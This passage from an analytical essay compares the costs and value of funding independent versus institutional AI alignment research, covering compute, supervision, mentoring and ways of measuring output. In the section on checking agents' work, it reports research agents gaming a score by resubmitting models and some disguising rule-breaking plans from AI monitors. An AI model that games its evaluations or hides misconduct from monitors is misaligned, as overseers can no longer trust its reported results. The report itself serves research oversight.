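Hiring takes time and money too. METR's process can involve a coding test, take-home work, interviews and about two days of in-person work, and METR pays candidates for the work tests and trials. The Long-Term Future Fund lost less on a poor choice because its commitments were smaller, while an employer who hires the wrong person may lose much more than a six-month stipend.

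Reserves let employees keep working when donations fall. Redwood recorded only $22,060 of income in 2024 but spent $2.9 million, using money left from earlier years. An independent researcher with no new income would have had to find another job or live on savings. Nonprofits often record a large grant all at once, so a year with little income isn't always an emergency, but they still need enough cash to cover that year's expenses.

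MIRI aims to hold two years' spending in reserve, which would have been $16 million at its projected 2026 budget, but it expected to end 2025 with $10 million. Its fundraiser and further donations then roughly tripled its reserves, and MIRI says in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that this will make it much more confident about hiring. The two-year target also delays the use of some donations, because a new post costing $300,000 a year requires another $600,000 in reserve. MIRI can still spend that money later, so it isn't part of the post's annual cost, but a donor who wants research this year should count the delay.

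Donors don't always want to pay for overhead. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes, says that most of its funding is tied to specific projects or causes. It says it especially values unrestricted money, partly because it can spend that money on strengthening core operations. A donor who funds only a project may be relying on others to cover overhead such as accounting.

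### Do larger organisations cost less per researcher?

In principle they should, because some costs don't depend on the number of staff. An organisation needs accounts and insurance whether it has five researchers or fifty:

cost per researcher = cost that each researcher adds + fixed costs / number of researchers

FAR AI's legal work, accounting and insurance cost $184,000 in 2024. If these costs stayed the same while the team grew from 15 to 30 researchers, the cost per researcher would fall from about $12,300 to $6,100, a small saving when a research-year costs at least $200,000. Spreading the $1.09 million spent on management over 30 researchers instead of 15 would save more, $36,000 per researcher, but only if the larger team needed no more managers or administrators.

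Spending per researcher would probably rise as an organisation grows, because coordination gets harder. A team of 15 has 105 possible pairs of colleagues, while a team of 30 has 435. Most pairs never need to work together, so coordination work doesn't quadruple, but someone has to divide up the research and make sure that two people aren't running the same experiment. Larger organisations may also take on more events and outside programmes, as FAR AI has, which raises spending per researcher even if the research itself gets cheaper.

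The available budgets show little sign of savings from growth. Forethought's cost per head barely changes in its expansion budget. FAR AI's pay and benefits grew 2.4 times between 2023 and 2024, while its other expenses, excluding grants, grew 2.7 times. Compute and events could explain the faster growth in other expenses, so this doesn't show that administration became less efficient. Apart says each person it adds to its remote programmes can cost less than the last. That is plausible for online events, where an extra participant needs no desk, but the same may not be true of an extra employee.

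Fixed costs matter more for very small organisations. The $184,000 that FAR AI spent on legal work, accounting and insurance would be 19% of Apart's budget. Apart budgets $107,600 for all its indirect costs, including a fiscal sponsor. By sharing a sponsor's lawyers and accountants, a group of eight gets some of the savings of a larger organisation without hiring anyone.

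## How does access to computing power and frontier models change the comparison?

The estimate of $125,000 for a year of independent research leaves out compute. This makes little difference for a mathematician, but for someone who trains AI models, compute can cost more than the researcher. The chips cost about the same whoever runs the experiment.

### What different kinds of research need

Mathematical and conceptual work needs the least compute. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT on which rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their questions is what changes when developers can deliberately make an AI system forget things. Work like this may need no computing beyond a subscription to an AI model. A $200 monthly subscription would cost $2,400 a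 year, about 2% of a $100,000 stipend.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, so it needs the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Many companies publish their models' weights, and the smaller models run on a single chip. Assuming a high-end Nvidia chip rents for $4 an hour, a researcher would spend about $8,000 a year to rent one for 40 hours a week, or about $35,000 to rent it continuously.

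Training experiments on small models can cost a similar amount. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The models had 4 billion and 0.5 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), and each training run took less than two hours. The whole search cost about $18,000, including the agents' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

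A later study shows how quickly the bill grows with the size of the model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. In the small runs, five agents worked on one fault for up to 48 hours, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent used about $4 of Claude an hour. If each also had one chip to itself at $4 an hour:

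small run = 5 agents × 48 hours × ($4 + $4) = $1,920

For models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents had eight chips each for a week:

large run = 12 agents × 168 hours × ($4 + 8 × $4) = about $73,000

The large run cost 38 times as much, and the true figure is higher because scoring took more chips. The agents submitted 341 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, and nearly every one went through 548 test conversations.

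| Kind of work | Example | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical or conceptual | AI subscription for a year | $2,400 |
| Interpretability on small open models | One chip, 40 hours a week for a year | $8,000 |
| Training small open models | Wen and colleagues' search | $18,000 |
| Training larger open models | Chen and colleagues' two large runs | $145,000 plus scoring |

Training a frontier model from scratch costs far more than any of these. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the compute for one in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars.

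Some projects start out cheap and become expensive. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who also have an Alignment Project grant, are working on an algorithm that should make the outcome of training easier to predict. The idea is theoretical, but they plan to test it at scale, and a funder of the early work may later have to pay for the test as well.

### What a shared compute bill does to the ratio

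Suppose an independent researcher costs $100,000 a year and an institutional post costs $300,000, both without compute, and the counterfactual shares are equal. The post has to produce three times as much to break even. If both researchers also need $100,000 of compute, it has to produce only twice as much:

break-even ratio = ($300,000 + $100,000) / ($100,000 + $100,000) = 2

| Compute for each researcher | Break-even ratio |
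|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| $18,000 | 2.7 |
| $100,000 | 2.0 |
| $300,000 | 1.5 |
| $1 million | 1.2 |

The post costs $200,000 more in every row, but that difference is a shrinking share of the total. A $1 million compute budget should go to the researcher who will use it best, even if someone else would accept lower pay. That researcher may well be independent.

Rough estimates for FAR AI show a similar pattern. A research-year there cost about $210,000 without compute and $480,000 with it, so compute came to $270,000. An independent researcher with a $100,000 stipend and the same compute would cost $370,000. Including compute therefore lowers the break-even ratio from 2.1 to 1.3.

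The two computing bills won't always be equal. An institution can share chips among its staff, so that fewer sit idle, and it may get a discount for buying in bulk. If it pays $60,000 for computing that costs an independent researcher $100,000, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.8. University overhead has the opposite effect. At a US university with a 60% overhead rate, $100,000 of rented computing costs the funder $160,000, and the ratio rises to 2.3.

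Free compute changes the cost ratio again if only philanthropic dollars count. If a cloud company gives each researcher $100,000 in credits, the donor again chooses between spending $100,000 and $300,000, a ratio of 3. The ratio of total costs, which include the credits, is still 2.

### Access that money can't buy

A bigger grant helps only if the researcher can buy what they need. Anyone can pay to query the leading companies' released models, but the companies don't sell the weights of those models, unfinished versions of them, or time on the systems that train them.

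In Wen and colleagues' study, one of the best methods that the agents found on small models improved results by only half a point, within the margin of error, when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The team suspects that its way of scoring the data was too crude. An outside group couldn't have run this test and would have published the small-model result without knowing about the problem.

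Chen and colleagues also had access that no grant could have paid for. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, but a fellowship doesn't usually bring this kind of access. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published four months earlier, noted that all the fellows' projects used open-weight models.

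OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a similar division. OpenAI thinks frontier companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. Independent researchers, by which it means anyone outside the companies, including university departments, often find such research difficult. OpenAI sees no advantage for the companies in many other kinds of research, and wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. The division seems broadly right, but OpenAI is partly responsible for it, since it could make the first kind of research easier for outsiders by giving them more access.

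Working at a company doesn't guarantee access to the best models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on them. But some company employees report having little more access than academics. Employees may also need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

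Some institutions outside AI companies get better access than an individual would. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises priority access to top models for its staff, and METR has free use of several companies' models.

This kind of access is hard to include in the break-even ratio because its value depends on the research question. An independent researcher can't answer a question that requires an unreleased model they don't have, however low their stipend, but the same access adds almost nothing to work on game theory. It makes more sense to choose the question first and then compare the people who are able to work on it.

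### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the largest recent attempt to give outside researchers both money and compute. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to fund more of the proposals reviewers had already vetted. Individual grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million (about $67,000 to $1.34 million) and can include compute and expert support.

The first round received more than 800 applications, of which UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. That acceptance rate of about 7.5% is much lower than the Long-Term Future Fund's 19%. The £27 million total averages £450,000 (about $600,000) a project, so OpenAI's money was enough for roughly 12 average projects.

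When the programme began, the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. Split evenly among 60 projects, the full amount would give each about £83,000 ($112,000), enough for one and a half of the large runs described above. An even split is unlikely, since the economists need far less computing power than someone training models.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), independent researchers could apply, but the programme would usually pair them with a sponsoring organisation to receive and manage the money. The lead applicant had to have an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant. PhD students could take part but could lead a project only if their university employed them.

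The programme also pays monthly in arrears, with an advance only in exceptional cases. A researcher with a $100,000 stipend and $100,000 of compute a year spends nearly $17,000 a month. A university can easily cover that until the payment arrives, but most individuals can't.

UK AISI's overhead rules are fairly generous to projects that use a lot of compute. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows a host to claim 20% of labour costs as overhead without further paperwork, and it counts cloud computing as a direct cost. A project with $100,000 of labour and $100,000 of cloud computing would therefore cost $220,000, compared with $320,000 at a US university charging 60% overhead on both.

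Other funders have similar eligibility rules. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) restricts funding to organisations with US charitable status or the equivalent, so a person working alone would have to find such an organisation to apply through.

The Alignment Project is closed to applications. In February 2026, UK AISI expected to open another round in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. UK AISI does expect to run more academic grant programmes, but these may be of little use to people without a university post.

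### Credits and open-weight models

Company credits are easier for individuals to use because they don't involve paying anyone a salary. Thinking Machines offers $50,000 in credits for its training service, nearly three times what Wen and colleagues spent on their whole search. But credits only work with one provider, and a researcher who builds a project around them may have to start paying or switch providers when they run out.

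Renting has its own risks. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* notes that most projects rent their compute, that prices are rising and that access may become unreliable. It also describes renting as a security problem and invites proposals for local compute, meaning hardware that the researchers control. Owning chips is a good deal for a group that will use them steadily for years, but it is harder to justify for someone on a six-month grant.

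Open-weight models partly solve the access problem, since anyone can download, inspect and retrain them. They are also close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

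Open models may be further behind than the best-known benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. These comparisons exclude unreleased models.

A model a few months behind the frontier is good enough for much alignment research, such as studying how deception arises in training. But checking whether a company's newest model is safe requires access to that model.

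The largest open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An H200, one of Nvidia's larger chips, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 of them. Servers usually have eight chips, which means renting three servers:

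24 chips × $4 an hour × 24 hours = about $2,300 a day

Running one copy of the model for a month costs about $69,000, though a compressed version would need fewer chips. Institutions have an advantage because three colleagues can often share a copy and pay $23,000 each, while an independent researcher has to pay the full amount or find others to share with.

### AI agents as a research input

Independent researchers can now also pay for some of the help that colleagues would give them. In Chen and colleagues' small runs, four AI agents reviewed the literature, and five others proposed methods, ran the experiments and shared their results on a forum. Other AI models checked the code for rule-breaking. By the estimate above, two days of this work cost about $1,920.

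Sharing results on the forum seems to have helped the agents. Their best method for reducing sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the forum, compared with 17.1% without it. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two figures do.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, whom they paid $150 an hour to propose 30 methods. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each method, so the proposals cost at most $36,000. Ten small agent runs, one for each fault in the study, would cost about $19,200. The agents found a better method than the best human proposal on all seven faults that the researchers chose to work on, after an average of 6.4 hours.

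The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, and because the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

The often-quoted $4 an hour for an agent covers only its use of Claude. Adding one chip brings the cost to $8 an hour, and Wen and colleagues averaged $22. Running one agent all year would cost $70,000 at $8 an hour and $193,000 at $22. An independent researcher with a $100,000 stipend and five agents would therefore spend between $350,000 and $964,000 on the agents, or 78 to 91% of the total. If independent and institutional researchers use the same agents, the break-even ratio falls to between 1.2 and 1.4. Few people would keep five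 agents busy all year, but even with part-time use, compute would be a large share of the budget.

Agents also change how much each researcher produces, which could favour either option. Suppose an employee costs $300,000 a year and produces three units of research, while an independent researcher costs $100,000 and produces one, making them equally cost-effective. Each then gets $100,000 worth of agents.

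If the agents add two units of output regardless of who directs them, the independent researcher produces three units for $200,000 and the employee produces five for $400,000, so the independent researcher is 20% more cost-effective. If the agents instead double each person's output, the independent researcher produces two units for $200,000 and the employee produces six for $400,000, so the employee is 50% more cost-effective.

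Chen and colleagues' results look more like the first case. They compared 30 runs that started from the human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. If an expert's idea doesn't change the result, there is little reason to pay more for the expert. In the earlier study, giving each agent a different starting point helped a lot, but even a vague one was enough.

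Both studies used problems with a score that agents could try to raise. Anthropic calls its problem unusually well suited to automation and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. Without a score, someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the answers are good, and the second case becomes more likely. Agents may therefore help independent researchers most on well-defined problems, and experienced researchers, wherever they work, most on vague ones.

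Someone also has to check the agents' work. AI monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. If a person spent 15 minutes on each method, checking them all would take about 400 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $60,000, roughly three times the estimated cost of the ten small runs. An independent researcher would have to check the methods alone, pay someone else to, or trust the monitors.

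## What is supervision worth, and what does it cost?

Besides checking results, a good supervisor helps choose the question, notices when an experiment can't answer it and tells the researcher when to give up. Employees usually get this help as part of the job. Independent researchers have to arrange it themselves or do without, and the estimate of $125,000 for a year of their work doesn't include the cost of supervision.

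### The case for institutions

Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund who later co-founded FAR AI, thought it was hard for people to do great work alone. In 2021 he was willing to fund independent research, but he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good fit for the applicant. He saw many grants to individuals as temporary support that gave talented people time to develop while organisations grew enough to hire them.

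Marius Hobbhahn made a similar argument in 2023. He called independent research a temporary solution for a small group of people. He argued that hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, and that most people get more done in a team. He admitted that he was biased, since he had just founded Apollo Research.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and has made grants through Manifund, doubted that more money alone would help. Even with far more to give away, he wasn't sure he would pay promising young researchers unconditionally for one to three years. They might not get much out of the time without mentors, useful feedback and sometimes access to frontier models.

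Supervision may save the most when a project is failing. Suppose a third of six-month projects are dead ends, and a researcher working alone takes the full six months to find out, while a supervisor notices after two. The supervisor saves four months on each dead end, or an average of 1.3 months per project. If the researcher spends that time on new projects that are as good on average as the old ones, output rises by 22%. The true gain is probably smaller, because supervisors miss some dead ends and stop some projects that would have worked.

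A funder usually gets this chance only when a grant comes up for renewal. Gleave said the Long-Term Future Fund set a higher bar for renewals because it took risks on first grants and didn't want to continue projects that clearly weren't working. But letting a grant expire is easier than firing someone, so Gleave thought grants were a good way to test people whom employers considered too risky to hire.

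### The replies

Applicants know things a grantmaker doesn't, such as which employers have turned them down, who already reads their drafts and how well they work alone. Many don't have the option of a supervised job. One commenter told Gleave that even entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence about a person's ability. Gleave largely agreed, and Asya Bergal, another of the fund's managers, gave this as a reason for funding independent work.

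Some researchers choose independence because they need little direction. The founders of the first alignment organisations had no alignment mentors, but this shows only that some people can manage without one, since nobody counts those who tried and gave up. Bergal knew of cases where mentoring made a big difference to independent applicants, and pointed out that many employees are self-directed too.

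It is also hard to tell who needs supervision. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Some said that a three-month fellowship project was often too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who work well only under close supervision. A funder with only a written application has even less evidence. The best evidence is probably the work an applicant has already done without a supervisor.

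Another objection is that supervisors pull people towards fashionable problems. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 52% of the final presentations were about interpretability, which MATS planned to make less dominant in later cohorts. Most mentors had shaped their scholars' projects, and some had assigned the topic or offered a list of topics. A commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* compared working in the better-funded areas of alignment to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

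In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replacing them with people who worked on easy, useless problems. Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two mentors, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar, and that a committee with experts in their field had advised on the decision. The critic conceded that they had given no argument for the accusation and called MATS exceptionally well run. They still thought that most of the field, including MATS, was choosing the wrong problems.

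Kidd and Oliver Habryka disagree about the scholars for a similar reason. Habryka thinks the typical MATS participant has got worse, and that many can't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputes this and says coding scores and mentors' ratings have risen. He accepts that mentors now care more about skill at running experiments and less about knowledge of strategy, but he considers that an improvement.

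Kidd suggested that a PhD could give exploratory researchers three to five years of funding and at least some mentoring. A researcher who favoured long grants with few conditions replied that university supervisors have their own incentives, since they and their students both need publications. This researcher knew about a dozen professors on a list of academics interested in AI safety, and thought perhaps one and a half of them would really welcome an exploratory student.

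The choice of problem can easily matter more than the quality of the supervision. If a supervisor makes someone 30% more productive but moves them to a question worth half as much, the value of their work falls by 35%:

1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65

A supervisor who moves someone from a worthless question to a useful one has the opposite effect, and inexperienced researchers are more likely to start with a worthless question. The objection is therefore strongest for experienced researchers with unusual ideas.

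Researchers who work in a group may still lack good supervision. Someone asked whether three people who each fell short of the Long-Term Future Fund's bar might get funding if they applied together. Linchuan Zhang thought this unlikely unless the group had better mentors or had shown that its members were good at keeping each other on track. He said he might be wrong, because working alone is unpleasant in many ways and company might help for reasons that are hard to specify. He guessed that the fund's past decisions had, if anything, slightly favoured individuals.

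### The price of a mentor's time

Suppose a senior researcher costs $400,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time, about four hours a week, on each junior. That adds $40,000 to the cost of each junior. If a junior costs $125,000 without supervision, their output has to rise by 32% to repay it:

required gain = $40,000 / $125,000 = 32%

If the junior also uses $100,000 of compute, the required gain falls to 18%, because the same supervision now improves the use of $225,000.

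This assumes a senior researcher's time is worth only what it costs. A funder might think a dollar spent on the senior's own research buys three or five times as much as a dollar spent on an unsupervised junior. The research the senior gives up would then be worth as much as $120,000 or $200,000 spent on unsupervised juniors, rather than $40,000.

| Value of the senior's research per dollar, relative to the junior's | Cost of supervision per junior | Required gain without compute | Required gain with $100,000 of compute |
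|---|---|---|---|
| Same | $40,000 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 times | $120,000 | 96% | 53% |
| 5 times | $200,000 | 160% | 89% |

In the middle row, a junior without compute has to produce almost twice as much as before. Few people would improve that much in a year, so an outstanding researcher should probably spend less than a tenth of their time on each junior, or mentor only the most promising ones.

Mentors often spend less. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort estimated that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. At $200 an hour and 50 weeks a year, that costs $20,000 to $30,000, which puts the required gain at 16 to 24%. These figures may leave out time spent selecting scholars or reading drafts. MATS promises at least one hour a week in its *Summer 2026* programme, though fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical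 research group, often get two or three.

Mentoring takes time away from research. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors about taking on one more scholar, 95% said they would make less progress on their own projects. But mentors also commonly said that their scholars had helped with those projects. If that help makes up for half of the time a mentor spends supervising, the cost of supervision and the required gain are halved.

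### Do mentored researchers produce more?

No controlled comparison shows whether supervision raises output by 16%, 32% or 96%. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the 24% of scholars who said they might otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor are a natural comparison group, but nobody measured what they would have produced. Scholars rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% considered mentoring the most valuable part of the programme, but these figures reflect how scholars felt more than what they achieved.

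In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Eight per cent said it had made their publication much better. These are large effects for a minority, and they reflect the whole programme, including the office, the other scholars and the stipend as well as supervision.

When surveyed in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, alumni most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A CV or a reference helps someone get a job but doesn't improve their research. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

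Supervision that doesn't pay for itself in the first year may do so later. If a $40,000 year of supervision makes someone 10% more productive for the rest of their career, the gain is worth $12,500 a year and covers the cost in 3.2 years. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, and if only that share of supervised people stay, the payback time rises to four years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, suggests that retention may be lower after short or remote fellowships. Valuing the mentor's research at three times its cost would triple the payback time to twelve years, a long time in a field that changes this quickly.

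### How fast organisations can grow

Gleave thought most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring people well, because people seem to learn research only through something like an apprenticeship. At that rate, an organisation with 20 researchers could hire two to six in a year and would take 2.6 to 7.3 years to double in size. Getting more advice from peers and giving senior staff assistants might at best double the growth rate. Technology companies can grow faster because they don't have to teach each new employee to program.

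The limited supply of mentors makes their time more valuable than their salaries suggest. If an organisation can't find another good mentor at the going rate, time spent supervising one junior is unavailable to the others. More money for juniors' salaries won't help much until there are more people to supervise them.

Gleave's estimate dates from 2021, but later evidence mostly fits it. Kidd estimated that the number of people working on AI safety research grew by 25% a year, while fellow applications to MATS grew by 80% a year and mentor applications by 120%. Organisations told MATS that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so they mostly hire people who need little supervision.

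Fellowships add to the demand for supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If each of them got a job that required a tenth of a senior researcher's time, together they would take up the full working time of 200 to 250 senior researchers. In early 2024, MATS estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers.

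Growth depends on money and policy as well as mentor time. MATS found that some large organisations had people to supervise new staff but no permission to hire them. In winter 2023–24, MATS had too little money to take all the scholars its mentors wanted. Kidd also blames funders for holding back young organisations, sometimes deliberately.

MATS has also gone from 20 mentors for 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 to 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. Cohort size grew by about 30% a year over that period, the top of Gleave's range, and the number of mentors grew faster. Most of these mentors give a few hours a week alongside another job, which is much easier to arrange than hiring a full-time supervisor. MATS expected to accept only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors in winter 2026, so people willing to mentor are easier to find than people MATS wants as mentors.

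Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, or 216% a year. Existing organisations couldn't grow that fast, so he wanted funders to support new ones, including fairly junior groups of up to five people. He suggested $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, including salary, office and compute. He expected some people in these groups to become good mentors by trying, as every senior researcher once had to. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise not have worked on safety at all.

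Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 60 MATS scholars, is more sceptical. He argues that founders constantly have to judge which work is worth doing, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear feedback when they are wrong. He struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder. At the top of Hobbhahn's range, a junior group would cost about as much per person as Forethought but have no senior supervisor. A funder should expect more from it than from five independent researchers only if the members clearly benefit from working together, which Zhang would also ask about.

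### Cheaper substitutes

A shared office gives researchers colleagues but no supervisor. Mox, a shared office in San Francisco used by many AI safety researchers, charges $800 a month for a desk, or $9,600 a year. A researcher who costs $125,000 a year would need to produce about 8% more to justify that expense. Donors also cover part of the cost. In early 2026, Mox had costs of about $130,000 a month and revenue of about $100,000. If prices rose in proportion to cover Mox's full costs, a desk would be about $12,500 a year, still half of what FAR AI spends per member of its hub.

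One person who works at Mox said that without it they would not have met many of the people they now work with every day. This is weak evidence because the comment appeared under a fundraising appeal. Still, meeting one good collaborator could easily be worth more than the rent.

A research manager helps people set goals, meet deadlines and overcome obstacles, but isn't necessarily an expert in their subject. According to *About my Job*, an account by a former MATS research manager, the work involves a half-hour meeting with each scholar every week and about an hour of follow-up. Much of the value comes from questioning plans before someone spends weeks on uninformative experiments.

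MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) advert offers a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley. At GovAI, an institute for AI governance, one manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows, according to its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* advert. At that ratio, a manager on the MATS salary would cost $8,700 to $18,000 per researcher per year, before taxes and benefits.

In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median scholar reported getting 10% more done because of research management. For a $125,000 researcher, that is worth $12,500 a year, roughly what the manager costs. But the median scholar also reported gaining only ten productive hours. That is 2.5% of a ten-week programme, and a 2.5% gain is worth about $3,100 a year for the same researcher.

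A third estimate uses scholars' and mentors' own valuations of the service. The median scholar valued it at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000. With about three scholars per mentor, their combined valuation is $2,000 per scholar for ten weeks, or $10,400 a year. Research management therefore seems to be worth about what it costs, and more for people who use a lot of compute.

It can also save mentors time. Ethan Perez, a mentor who tried it first, said that notes from the manager's meetings gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins. But a manager can't replace a mentor completely, because a researcher who is efficiently pursuing the wrong question needs someone who knows the subject. At GovAI, the manager keeps the project moving, while supervisors are still mainly responsible for feedback on fellows' work.

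Part-time mentors can provide supervision. Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, one hour a week costs $7,500 a year, which pays for itself if the supervised researcher's output rises by 6%. Finding a good mentor may be harder than paying one, since many of the best don't need the extra income and have employers who want their time.

Remote programmes spread mentoring more widely. SPAR, a part-time remote programme without stipends, accepted about 300 people in one round, around three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants have much less research impact on average, though he noted that the programmes differ in many ways. AI Safety Camp is also online and part-time. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) found it incredibly cheap for what it achieved, but less useful to them than MATS. Such programmes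 may be a good first test of whether someone can do research, but people working a few hours a week produce much less research than people on full-time grants.

Funders could also offer bounties, paying only for finished answers. Nobody would have to supervise the work, but someone would still have to set and judge the bounties, and Nanda expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent doing that. Bounties are also hard to live on. One researcher couldn't justify working nine months for a probable £60,000, because they would get nothing if they failed.

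AI models can take over some routine feedback, but they may make human supervision more valuable for beginners. Teams told MATS that experienced engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite the code later. Most of the teams expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years and demand for people with good research judgement to rise.

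An independent researcher could combine several of these substitutes. A desk at $9,600, a research manager at about $13,000 and an hour of mentoring a week at $7,500 come to about $30,000 a year. This raises the cost of a research-year from $125,000 to $155,000, so output has to rise by 24% to keep output per dollar the same. Forethought's average of $317,000, which already includes its managers, is about twice the cost with this support and 2.5 times the cost without it. Someone who already has good colleagues and works well alone may need only the mentor.

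## How can research outputs of different kinds be put on one scale?

Costs are measured in dollars, but research output has no common unit. In a year, someone working alone might write a forum essay that introduces a useful concept, while a team of five might publish papers, build a test that AI companies run on their models, and train two junior researchers. To calculate value per dollar, a funder has to decide how many essays are worth one test. A funder who simply counts outputs assumes an answer without justifying it, and the count often favours either independent or institutional research.

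### Papers, citations and adoption

Counting papers favours organisations, because their employees have co-authors and managers who expect publications, while many independent researchers publish on forums. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists about 800 links, found by going through every post on the Alignment Forum, a year of Twitter, and preprints. A count of papers would miss part of that work. It would also reward writing up research more than doing it. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already done much of their research when they got a grant to write academic papers, but a paper count at that point would have included none of it.

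Teams also gain from the usual way of counting joint papers, which gives every author full credit. If five employees write five papers together, each gets credit for five. If the credit for each paper is split equally among its authors, each employee gets credit for one, the same as someone who writes one paper alone.

Publication is a poor measure of value. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI models can anticipate researchers' choices, treats published papers as a record of what a community chose to pursue and acknowledges that an idea nobody pursued could still be valuable. This matters for independent researchers, some of whom work alone because no organisation is interested in their question.

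Citations at least show that someone noticed the work. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the slope of a line through a paper's citations over time. A paper that goes from 10 to 70 citations in a year has a velocity of 5 a month. The measure favours practical improvements that many other projects can reuse, which *TastyBench* considers an advantage. For an alignment funder it is partly a drawback, because a trick that makes training cheaper can collect citations from people with no interest in alignment. Citations also arrive too late to help a funder decide whether to renew a six-month grant. Studies of other sciences rely heavily on citations, but few of those sciences publish as much on forums as alignment research does.

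Counting users favours people who build tools, wherever they work, over theorists, whose ideas may have no users for years. It also favours company safety teams, because their own employer can adopt their results. Credit for shared tools is hard to divide. Even if we knew how many people use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, we wouldn't know how many to credit to the three months of independent work that a Manifund regrantor helped fund.

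### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs training programmes, tried weighting research time instead of counting outputs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains its 2023 model, which measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness, starting now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. Adversarial robustness means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

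Other research counts for more or less than this, depending on seven terms:

QARYs per person = scientist-equivalence × ability × career total of (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying)

| Term | What it measures | Values in the model |
|---|---|---|
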